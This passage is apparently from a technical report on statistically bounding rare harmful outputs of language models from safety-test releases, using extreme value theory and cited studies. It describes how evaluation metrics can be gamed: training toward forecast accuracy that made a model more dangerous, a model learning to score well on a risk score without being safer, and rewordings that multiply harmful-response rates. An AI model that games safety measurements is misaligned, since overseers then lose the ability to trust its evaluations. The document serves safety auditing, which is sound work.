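1. The likelihood contains *F* and *f* only at 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61. All six of those values belong to φ. The 20 highest scores enter only through [1 − *F*(4.61)]<sup>20</sup>, which is β<sup>20</sup>.
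2. Two distributions with the same φ therefore have exactly the same likelihood, even if one has no scores above 5 and the other has half of its top scores above 1,000.
3. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution of *S* for a given φ is:

$$p(S\mid\varphi,\text{release}) = \frac{L(\varphi)\,p(\varphi)\,p(S\mid\varphi)}{L(\varphi)\,p(\varphi)} = p(S\mid\varphi)$$

The likelihood cancels, so whatever the auditor believed about *S* for a given φ before seeing the release, they must still believe afterwards.

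The rate of scores above 10 is β*S*(10). The release provides good evidence that β is about 1%, but none about *S*(10), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The rate could therefore be anything from zero to β. More tests would not help if the developer kept publishing the same three percentiles, because the uncertainty about *S*(10) comes entirely from withheld data. After a billion tests, the auditor would know β almost exactly, but the rate could still be anything from zero to 1%.

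The mean and standard deviation give some information about the top scores, but they lowered the largest possible hidden count only from 20 to 19, so most of the uncertainty remains.

Statisticians call *S* unidentified. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, notes that a Bayesian can always analyse a model with unidentified parameters by specifying a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, but that the data will be uninformative about some quantities. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) describes such a parameter as "identified from the prior but not the likelihood".

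The auditor's overall belief about *S* can still change if the prior links it to φ. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) calls this indirect learning and says it is common in practice. Assuming a family of distributions creates the strongest possible link, because the same parameters determine both the tail and the rest of the curve. Once the auditor assumes an exponential distribution, learning λ from the lower scores also fixes *S*.

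### A narrow interval from an assumed family

For an exponential distribution, the rate of scores above 10 is *e*<sup>−10λ</sup>. The middle 95% of the updated distribution for λ runs from about 0.953 to 1.048. The 95% credible interval for the rate is therefore:

$$e^{-10.48}\ \text{to}\ e^{-9.53} \;\approx\; 0.0028\%\ \text{to}\ 0.0072\%$$

This is about one response in 35,000 to one in 14,000. The one-sided 95% limit is 0.0067%, around 200 times lower than the 1.39% that the auditor could guarantee from the basic release without assuming a shape for the distribution. It is also over 20 times lower than the 0.15% bound the auditor would get from knowing that none of the 2,000 responses had scored above 10. The extra precision must come from the choice of distribution family, because the tests could not have provided it.

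The estimate for scores above 10 comes mostly from how scores are distributed below 2.30. If the developer had withheld the 99th percentile, the auditor's interval would be practically unchanged, at 0.0027% to 0.0073%. The exponential formula extends the pattern below 2.30 to a region where the auditor has no data.

Item-level data would not narrow the interval much either. With all 2,000 scores, it would run from 0.0029% to 0.0070%. But the auditor could then compare the 20 highest scores with what the exponential family predicts, and might find that the family does not fit.

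An auditor might allow for doubt about the family by giving 90% probability to an exponential distribution and 10% to one that is exponential up to 4.61 but whose share *S*(10) is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1%. The one-sided 95% limit then rises from 0.0067% to about 0.5%. The release cannot change the 90% figure, because the three percentiles are equally likely under both distributions. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* finds a similar problem in one of the cases it examines, where the probability of a restriction never reaches zero or one, however much data accumulates.

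### When a prior carries real information

An auditor may still have reason to use a prior for the tail. The proof shows only that the released percentiles provide no information about *S*, and other tests may provide some. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes identify a parameter that the likelihood alone cannot.

Suppose the auditor has item-level data from earlier models that took the same test. Those models gave 300 responses with scores above 4.61, and three of these scored above 10. With a uniform prior, the auditor's distribution for *S*(10), the share of responses above 4.61 that also score above 10, becomes Beta(4, 298), with a mean of 1.3%. If the same distribution applies to the new model, the estimated rate of scores above 10 among all its responses has a mean of about 0.014% and a one-sided 95% upper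 limit of about 0.03%.

An auditor who doubts that the earlier models are a reliable guide may count each response from those models as a tenth of a response, which raises the limit to about 0.1%. All the results below use the same three percentiles and differ almost entirely because of what the auditor assumes about the tail.

| Assumption about the share of top scores above 10 | Average rate | One-sided 95% limit |
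|---|---|---|
| Exponential family | 0.005% | 0.0067% |
| Earlier models, at full weight | 0.014% | 0.03% |
| Earlier models, at one-tenth weight | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 90% exponential family, 10% uniform | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Other fields also combine limited measurements with earlier knowledge of extreme values. *Prediction of Rare Channel Conditions using Bayesian Statistics and Extreme Value Theory* (2024) estimates an extreme percentile of a wireless channel at a new location. It updates a prior for that percentile with a few measurements taken there. Bornn and colleagues studied sporting careers, some too short to estimate an athlete's percentiles reliably. They assumed that the percentiles of different careers came from a common distribution, so longer careers could inform estimates for shorter ones.

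A sceptic can object that the auditor still cannot check what such a prior adds against the release. Gustafson raises a version of this issue in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*. Without a prior, the analyst eventually learns the range of values compatible with the data, which in the example is zero to 1%. A prior adds a distribution over that range, and Gustafson investigates whether having it leads to better decisions.

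The distribution is useful if the prior accurately describes how models vary. If an auditor used such a prior for many models, 95% of the 95% credible intervals would contain the true rate, even though no release had determined the tail. This coverage is an average over models, so an auditor can't rely on it for a new model that differs from all the earlier ones.

To justify a prior for the tail, an auditor would need evidence that the earlier tests are comparable. The developer should have used the same scoring scale and scorer, and similar prompts, because a stricter scorer could change the share of top responses that score above 10 without any change in the models. The earlier data should also include every model tested, not just those the developer chose to share. The models also need similar safeguards. If new safety training blocks most moderately harmful responses but misses the worst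 ones, the share of top scores above 10 will rise, even as β falls.

The auditor should also check how much the earlier models differ from one another. If all three scores above 10 came from one model, pooling the 300 responses would hide the large variation in the share between models, and the 0.03% limit would be too low. The auditor can test the prior by leaving out each earlier model in turn, predicting its rate from its percentiles and the other models' tails, and comparing the prediction with its actual scores. With only three or four earlier models, this test could expose a bad prior, but passing it would be weak evidence that the prior is good.

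## Extrapolating past the highest released percentile

The released percentiles give an auditor no reason to prefer one tail to another, so an auditor with no comparable earlier models needs a reason from elsewhere. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with values so extreme that few or none have been observed, such as record storms and market crashes, may provide one. Kallehauge notes that without a statistical model, an analyst needs at least a million observations to estimate the value that one observation in a million exceeds. With extreme value theory, the analyst can fit a curve to the highest scores in a much smaller sample and extend it.

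### Why high scores tend towards one family of curves

The theory starts with maxima. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests, records only the highest score, and repeats the exercise for larger and larger *n*. To compare these maxima, a statistician subtracts a suitable number *b<sub>n</sub>* from each one and divides by another, *a<sub>n</sub>*. Fisher and Tippett, and later Gnedenko, showed that under mild conditions the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles into one family of shapes. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial defects, gives the formula. With ξ for the tail index, it is:

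$$G(x) = \exp\left[-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right]$$

A formula for all the scores above a high threshold, *u*, follows in three steps.

1. As in Wilks's method, the maximum of *n* independent scores is at or below a given score with probability *F<sup>n</sup>*, where *F* is the share of responses at or below that score. For large *n*, *F<sup>n</sup>* at the score *a<sub>n</sub>x* + *b<sub>n</sub>* is therefore close to *G*(*x*), and *n* ln *F* is close to −(1 + ξ*x*)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>.
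2. *F* is nearly 1 in the tail, where −ln *F* is almost equal to 1 − *F*. The share of responses above *a<sub>n</sub>x* + *b<sub>n</sub>* is therefore about (1 + ξ*x*)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>/*n*.
3. Among responses above *u*, the share that exceed it by more than *y* is the ratio of two such expressions. The *n* cancels, and the other constants combine into a single scale, σ:

$$P(X > u+y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

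This is the generalized Pareto distribution. When ξ is zero, it becomes the exponential curve *e*<sup>−*y*/σ</sup>. The scale σ sets how quickly scores thin out just above the threshold, and the tail index ξ determines how quickly they thin out further up.

| Tail index | Behaviour of the tail | Distributions with such a tail |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Ends at a highest possible score, *u* + σ/\|ξ\| | Uniform |
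| Zero | Falls exponentially in the limit | Exponential, normal, lognormal |
| Positive | Falls as a power law | Pareto, Cauchy |

If the formula holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one, with the same tail index ξ and an adjusted scale. Analysts can therefore check a fit by raising the threshold. An estimate of ξ that keeps changing suggests that the formula does not yet apply.

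The theorem narrows the possible tail curves to a two-parameter family, but only in the limit as the threshold rises. It does not determine how high the threshold must be for this family to fit well. As with the convexity assumption, the fitted curve can miss a separate cluster of very severe responses that has not appeared in any test.

### Three tails that match the release

Suppose the formula does hold above 4.61, the 99th percentile in the example release, and that the scale is 1. The harm threshold of 10 is 5.39 higher, so the rate of severe harm with a tail index of 0.3 is:

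$$0.01\times(1+0.3\times5.39)^{-1/0.3} \approx 0.0004$$

The same calculation for two other values of the tail index gives very different rates.

| Tail index | Highest possible score | Rate of scores above 10 | Expected number in a billion responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 7.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | No limit | 0.000045 | 45,000 |
| 0.3 | No limit | 0.0004 | 400,000 |

All three tails can be joined to the same curve below 4.61, so they match every released percentile equally well. The released standard deviation does not reliably distinguish them either. If the scores below 4.61 are exponential, the three distributions have standard deviations of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.04, and the sampling error for 2,000 exponential scores is about 0.03.

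The scale is also an assumption, because it equals the share of responses above 4.61 divided by the density at 4.61, and the developer has not released that density. With a tail index of −0.3 and a scale of 2, the highest possible score would be about 11.3 instead of 7.94, and the rate of scores above 10 would be about 0.00004, almost the same as for the exponential tail.

The maximum in the fuller version helps somewhat in choosing between the tails. The chance that the largest of 20 scores above 4.61 rounds to 7.9 is about 0.013% for a bounded tail with index −0.3 and scale 1, 3.6% for the exponential tail and 1.3% for the heavy one. The maximum is therefore strong evidence against that particular bounded tail. But it favours the exponential tail over the heavy one by less than three to one, and the rates of severe harm under those two tails differ ninefold.

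### What the individual scores would add

With item-level data, the auditor could estimate both parameters from the 20 scores above 4.61. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard large-sample result for the error of the tail index, where *m* is the number of exceedances:

$$\text{SE}(\hat\xi) \approx \frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{m}}$$

For 20 exceedances and a tail index near zero, the standard error of the estimated index is about 0.22. An auditor who estimated the index as zero would have a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.44, which includes the indices of all three tails in the example.

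The uncertainty about severe harm is larger than these figures might suggest, because the score of 10 lies so far above the data. The table shows how this uncertainty shrinks with more tests if the tail is exponential. The calculation uses the large-sample errors of both parameters, so the first row is only a rough guide.

| Tests | Scores above 4.61 | Standard error of the tail index | 95% interval for the rate above 10 | Expected scores above 10 |
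|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.22 | Within a factor of 100 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.07 | Within a factor of 4 | 0.9 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 | Within a factor of 1.6 | 9 |

For 2,000 tests, the interval runs from about one response in 2 million to one in 200 (0.5%). The upper end is higher than the 0.15% bound that the auditor can get from knowing only that no score was above 10. Even with full disclosure, the auditor would therefore have too few high scores to extrapolate usefully. For 200,000 tests, the fitted tail is accurate, but the auditor could also estimate the rate to within a factor of about two by counting the severe scores, of which there would be about nine. Fitting a tail helps most when the number of tests is between 2,000 and 200,000.

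The auditor could use more of the data by lowering the threshold to 2.30, the 90th percentile. Fitting the curve to all 200 scores above 2.30 would reduce the factor of 100 to about 25, but the auditor would have to assume that one formula holds for the whole range above 2.30. If the tail changes shape at 4.61, the 180 extra scores are evidence only about the part below 4.61.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

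Jones and colleagues used the same theory to forecast how language models will behave in much larger deployments. They extrapolate the elicitation probabilities of prompts instead of severity scores. A probability cannot exceed 1, so they first convert each one into an elicitation score, which has no upper limit:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln e(x))$$

An elicitation probability of 0.001 becomes a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.37. Their forecast assumes that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the limit for maxima when the tail index is zero. The share of a Gumbel distribution above ψ is:

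$$S(\psi) = 1-\exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/s}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/s}$$

The approximation holds for high scores because 1 − *e*<sup>−ε</sup> is close to ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line in ψ, so the forecast takes only four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and use their ranks to estimate what share of all prompts would score higher than each one.
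3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares by least squares.
4. For a deployment of *n* prompts, extend the line until the share reaches 1/*n*, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The case for a tail index of zero is suggestive but not a proof. Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a model's errors fall predictably as developers use more computation. They argue that trying more prompts is also a kind of search, so its results may improve with similar regularity.

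Tests of the method used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. The test sets contained 100 to 1,000 prompts, and most of the simulated deployments contained 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores, so typical prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones.

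| Measure | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error for the highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Error for the share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error for the chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of forecasts that underestimate the highest elicitation probability | 34% | 72% |

The errors are averages in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. The straight line is clearly better than the baseline, especially at avoiding underestimates, which are the dangerous errors. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that share and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses are more worrying for an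 auditor than the average error.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is easy to compute but usually tiny. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled many responses and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). On individual questions, the error was 0.06 with the straight line and 0.12 with the baseline, but the two methods performed similarly when averaged over ten questions. They caution that the questions were synthetic and that a model's choices may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

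#### The missing margin of error

Jones and colleagues do not attach an uncertainty estimate to their forecasts and suggest adding one in later work. A rough calculation shows how large the uncertainty can be. Suppose that the fitted line gives the worst of 1,000 prompts an elicitation probability of 0.001, and that the score rises by 0.46 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for the worst of a million prompts is then 18%. But even an efficient estimate of the slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. A slope one standard error lower gives a forecast of 6%, and a slope one standard error higher gives 33%. This range leaves out any error from the line not staying straight, which is the error an auditor can least easily check.

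The experiments also simulated deployments much smaller than real ones. The simulated deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets, while a billion prompts would be six orders larger than a test set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching such sizes takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The added distance on the plot is small, but nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale.

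*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) criticises the earlier forecasts for relying on hand-made stand-ins for harm, such as a particular sentence, and instead uses a second model to judge whether each response is harmful. It reports that the resulting probabilities, combined with extreme value theory, accurately predict average and worst-case harm on untested prompts. However, it finds that innocuous rewording can change a prompt's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on which wordings the test set includes.

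An outsider cannot make either kind of forecast from the example release, which has one response per prompt and no elicitation probabilities. But a developer that had measured those probabilities could make the straight-line forecast reproducible by publishing only the ten highest elicitation scores and the number of prompts tested. An outsider could then also check whether the ten points lie on a line when plotted.

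### How tail estimates go wrong

Zhou asked whether two language models could have the same average toxicity and similar bad cases but differently shaped tails. To avoid false positives, Zhou set five checks in advance.

1. The two models have practically equal mean scores.
2. They have practically equal averages over the worst tenth of their scores.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
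4. A statistical test, the Anderson–Darling test, does not reject the generalized Pareto curve for either model.
5. Each estimate of the tail index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points.

Even then, the tails count as different only if the 95% intervals for the two tail indices do not overlap and the estimates are more than 0.10 apart. Zhou applied these rules to four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using up to 30,000 prompts per model and the toxicity classifier Detoxify. No pair of models met them, but three results would have looked like discoveries without the checks.

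In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the same number of tests as in the example release, Zhou added random noise to one model's inputs, and its estimated tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold in each condition, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.26 under the standard-error formula. A difference of 0.28 could therefore easily have arisen by chance. The generalized Pareto curve fitted well in both conditions, but a good fit does not make the difference more reliable.

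The scoring scale produced another false result. Detoxify gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and when Zhou fitted the top 5% of these scores, the tail indices ranged from 0.9 to 1.2. Those values suggest an extremely heavy tail, but a score that cannot exceed 1 cannot follow a power law indefinitely. The scores were piling up under the cap. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the scores in the top 1% were above 0.9, and an estimate from that top 1% was −1.01, the opposite extreme. Zhou then converted each score *s* to log-odds, which have no upper limit:

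$$s' = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The curve then fitted the top 1% for all four models, with tail indices between −0.18 and 0. The tail index therefore depends on the scoring scale as well as the model. For example, severity scores that follow an exponential distribution have a tail index of 0, but if the developer published *e* raised to the power of each score, the same responses would have a tail index of 1. Scores can also pile up at the top of a severity scale that has a fixed maximum.

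The remaining false result depended on the threshold. Zhou compared the models at five thresholds after converting the scores. At the 97th percentile, one pair appeared to differ by 0.139, with intervals that did not overlap. No pair appeared to differ at the other four thresholds. One model's estimate varied so much between thresholds that the apparent difference was within its normal variation. An analyst who reported only the 97th percentile would have published a false difference.

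#### How many high scores are enough?

Zhou also calculates how many exceedances each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in tail index, Δξ, at the usual 5% significance level:

$$m \ge \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.10 between tails close to exponential requires about 1,570 exceedances. That takes about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile, or 157,000 if it is the 99th. Zhou describes this as a minimum, because the protocol's own rule is stricter than the test the formula is based on. In simulations with around 1,500 exceedances, the protocol detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time and a difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time.

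The study leaves open the possibility that tail shapes sometimes differ. Only one of the six pairs had sufficiently similar means and bad cases to compare, and its estimated difference was 0.095, just below the cutoff. Zhou chose the 99th percentile for the final comparison after seeing where the curve fitted. With 30,000 prompts, that leaves 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. Zhou acknowledges that the protocol has not yet confirmed a real difference on language-model data, so there is better evidence that it rejects false findings than that it recognises true ones.

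### Checks an outsider can run

Most of these checks need individual scores, but an auditor can run some of them on a summary release.

| Check | Can an outsider run it? | Result for the example release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal means | Yes, if both models' means, standard deviations and numbers of tests are public | Needs a second model |
| Equal averages over the worst tenth | Only if the developer publishes these averages and their uncertainty | Not available |
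| Enough exceedances | Yes, from the number of tests and the percentile | Fails, with 20 instead of 500 |
| Curve fits the top scores | No | Unknown |
| Stable across thresholds | Only roughly, from several high percentiles | Not available |

An outside auditor can therefore often show that a claim about the tail rests on too little data, but cannot confirm that a claim is sound. If the developer describes how it scores responses, the auditor can also check whether the scoring scale is capped.

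One more percentile would allow a rough estimate of the tail index. If a single generalized Pareto curve holds from the 90th percentile upwards, the gaps between the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles grow by a constant factor, 10<sup>ξ</sup>. This gives:

$$\xi = \log_{10}\frac{Q_{99.9}-Q_{99}}{Q_{99}-Q_{90}}$$

In the example, a 99.9th percentile of 6.9 would give a tail index of about zero, and one of 9.2 would give about 0.3. For 2,000 exponential scores, the standard error of this estimate would be roughly 0.12. This is smaller than the 0.22 for the 20 highest scores because the method assumes that the same curve fits ten times as much of the data. If a larger test set provided a still higher percentile, the auditor could repeat the calculation further up the tail and see whether the estimate changes.

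### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Developers might also change the model so that simple forecasts work better. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) first work out why the straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues fails.

| Source of error | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in the highest test scores | Too high on average when the line uses ten scores |
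| A curved tail | Too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, too high if it is lighter |
| A rare kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack | Too low |

Chance variation affects every model in the same way, apart from the scale of its scores, but the other two errors depend on the model. A kind of prompt missing from the test is especially troublesome, because no method can detect the gap from the test scores if the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

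Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates using toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts underestimated the worst prompt only 34% of the time. A likely reason is that they generated all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction, so their test sets were less likely to lack a whole kind of prompt.

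To make a model more predictable, Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could also become predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they block the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

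In the main language-model experiment, the model plays a game in which it must keep a password secret. The test set has 44 prompts, and the deployment set has 891, including a few strong attacks that the test set usually lacks. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the error fell by a factor of 14.

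In an earlier version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum trained without the block on riskier adjustments. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. An auditor who judged the model by its forecast accuracy would have preferred the more dangerous version.

#### Is the forecast still good evidence?

The best supporting evidence comes from measurements that Schwarzer and Niekum left out of training. They tried five other forecasting methods on a harder version of the game, and the squared error of each fell by a factor of at least 153. Because the risk score covered only the first word-fragment of a reply, they also checked whether the models had merely learned to leak the password later. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times, including 170 times only after the first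 fragment, while the trained model never leaked it. If those replies were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the trained model's leak rate at about 0.04%, but four replies came from each prompt, so the real bound is weaker.

These checks show that training changed the model's behaviour, at least for the kinds of attack used in training, but not that the forecast would detect a kind of attack missing from both training and testing. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords but not new kinds of task, and they trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. In their early runs on WildChat prompts, training also stopped the models from answering normally.

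Training can reduce the forecast error without straightening the tail, because squeezing the highest scores closer together makes any forecast more accurate. In one set of password runs, the squared error fell by a factor of 185, but when Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to undo the squeezing, the forecast was worse than before training. They treat this rescaling as a diagnostic, since other ways of rescaling would give different results. A gentler form of training, which limits both the squeezing and the overall change to the model, reduced the squared error by factors of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on WildChat. After rescaling, most of the improvement in the password game and all of it on WildChat remained.

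A low forecast, like a set of clean tests, is evidence of safety only if safe models produce it more often than dangerous ones. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against the risk score might learn to score well without becoming safer, which can make a low forecast weaker evidence. Accurate past forecasts for ordinary models are also little reason to trust forecasts for models trained this way. For such a model, an auditor should give the forecast less weight than behavioural tests that were not used in training. An auditor can't tell from a published forecast whether the risk score was used in training, so they have to ask the developer.

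## Moving from test results to repeated use in deployment

An auditor who has estimated or bounded the rate of harm per response, *p*, still needs to know how people use the model to predict harm in deployment. If users send each prompt once, *p* is enough to predict the number of harmful responses. If they retry prompts, the auditor also needs to know how much the risk varies between prompts.

### When users ask each prompt once

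As long as deployment prompts resemble the test prompts, the expected number of harmful responses in *N* is *N* × *p*, regardless of how the risk is spread between prompts. In the fuller version of the example release, the upper bound on *p* is 0.15%, so the expected number of severe responses in a billion is at most 1.5 million. In the basic version, the upper bound on *p* is 1.39%, so the expected number is at most 13.9 million.

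The same formula holds when users repeat their prompts, as long as they repeat dangerous prompts no more often than safe ones. A malicious user who finds a prompt that produces harmful behaviour and keeps using it will push the total above *N* × *p*.

### When users try again

Suppose a prompt "fails" whenever the model gives a harmful response to it, and a user tries each prompt *m* times. If the tries are independent, a prompt with elicitation probability *e* fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The share of prompts that fail at least once is the average of this over all prompts:

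$$R_m = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-e)^m\right]$$

The average rate does not determine *R<sub>m</sub>*, but it does set limits:

$$p \;\le\; R_m \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^m$$

The lower limit holds because a prompt that fails on its first try has failed within *m* tries. *R<sub>m</sub>* equals *p* when every prompt either always fails or never does, since retrying then never changes the outcome.

For the upper limit, plot 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*m*</sup> against *e*. The curve flattens as *e* rises, so it lies on or below its tangent at *e* = *p*:

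$$1-(1-e)^m \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^m + m(1-p)^{m-1}(e-p)$$

The average of *e* is *p*, so the last term disappears when the auditor averages both sides over all prompts. *R<sub>m</sub>* reaches this limit when all prompts have the same elicitation probability.

With an average failure rate of 1% and 100 tries per prompt, the share of prompts that fail at least once could therefore be anything from 1% to 63%. A beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9 has the same average but gives a share between these extremes. About half of its prompts fail less than once in 10,000 tries, while a few fail often. To calculate *R<sub>m</sub>* for this distribution, the auditor can update it after each harmless response. After *j* harmless responses, the chance that the next one is also harmless is (9.9 + *j*)/(10 + *j*). Multiplying these chances for *j* = 0 to 99 gives 78%, so 22% of prompts fail at least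 once.

| Tries per prompt | All prompts alike | Beta distribution | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 1% |

If users try a million prompts 100 times each, they will get about a million harmful responses in all three cases. These come from about 634,000 prompts if all prompts are equally likely to fail, but from only 10,000 if a few always fail and the rest never do. If one harmful response is enough to cause the damage, as with instructions for making a weapon, the number of prompts that fail at least once matters more than the total number of harmful responses. Risk concentrated in a few prompts may also be easier to fix, because a developer that finds those prompts can block them.

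In the fuller version of the example release, the bound of 0.15% on *p* means at most 14% of prompts would produce severe harm within 100 tries. For the basic version, the limit is 75%. More tests would lower these limits, but only repeated tries of the same prompts would show how the risk is spread across them.

### A second try at each prompt

A developer can measure this spread by running every test prompt twice and publishing *d*, the share of prompts that fail both times. A prompt with elicitation probability *e* fails both times with probability *e*². So *d* is the average of *e*², which equals *p*² plus the variance of *e*.

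| Distribution of risk (average 1%) | Prompts that fail both times | Chance that a prompt that failed once fails again |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts alike | 0.01% | 1% |
| Beta distribution | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 1% | 100% |

This extra figure distinguishes the three cases, and at its two extremes it fully determines how failure rates vary across prompts. If *d* equals *p*², the variance is zero and every prompt has the same chance of failing. If *d* equals *p*, each prompt either always fails or never does.

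Between the extremes, *d* narrows the range of possible shares of prompts that fail in repeated use, but doesn't determine the exact share. When *p* is 1% and *d* is 0.1%, between 10% and 60% of prompts could fail at least once in 100 tries. The share is 10% if 10% of prompts each fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. It is 60% if about 0.09% of prompts always fail and each of the others fails about 0.9% of the time.

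The proof uses the same idea as the bounds on the hidden count. An auditor who knows the averages of *e* and *e*² can calculate the average of any quadratic in *e*. One quadratic meets the curve 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>100</sup> at *e* = 0, touches it at 0.1 and never rises above it, so its average is a lower limit on the curve's average. Another meets the curve at *e* = 1, touches it near 0.009 and never falls below it, which gives the upper limit.

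An auditor who is willing to assume a beta distribution can calculate both of its parameters from the two published figures:

$$a+b = \frac{p-d}{d-p^2}, \qquad a = p\,(a+b)$$

When *p* is 1% and *d* is 0.1%, the sum is 10 and *a* is 0.1, which gives the 22% in the table. Assuming a beta distribution therefore replaces a range of 10% to 60% with a single number.

Sampling error is also a problem because double failures are rare. In 2,000 prompts with an average rate of 1%, the developer should expect 0.2 double failures if all prompts are alike, 2 under the beta distribution and 20 if a few always fail. Rerunning only the prompts that failed the first time would be more efficient, since *d* is *p* multiplied by the chance that such a prompt fails again. About 20 of the 2,000 prompts would fail the first time. If the developer ran each of those ten more times, about 2, 20 or 200 of the 200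 new responses would be harmful in the three cases respectively. This does not help with severe harm in the fuller example release, because no prompt failed there.

### An experiment with 10,000 responses per query

Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repetition directly. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries, none of which used a jailbreak. They first collected one "greedy" response to each query, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 random responses per query and used a second model to judge which were harmful.

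| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If all queries had carried the same risk, nearly every query would have failed at least once in 10,000 tries, even at an average rate of 0.3%. If only a few queries had carried any risk, the share of queries that failed would hardly have risen with more tries. The real models fall between these extremes, although the comparison is rough because a greedy response is not a random draw.

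The judge may also have inflated the right-hand column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 at random, 63% of safe queries would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and a share based on "at least one" failure is especially sensitive to them.

The number of tries can change which model looks safer. The larger Llama model initially gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 tries per query. A developer that chose the number of tries after seeing the results could pick one that favoured its own model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting safety results at numbers of tries fixed in advance.

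Users who retry may also reword their request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each query, then compared the original wording with the paraphrase they estimated to be most dangerous. Switching to that paraphrase raised the share of queries that drew a harmful response within 100 tries from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A rate measured by repeating one wording can therefore greatly understate a persistent user's chance of getting a harmful response.

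#### Getting the same estimate from fewer responses

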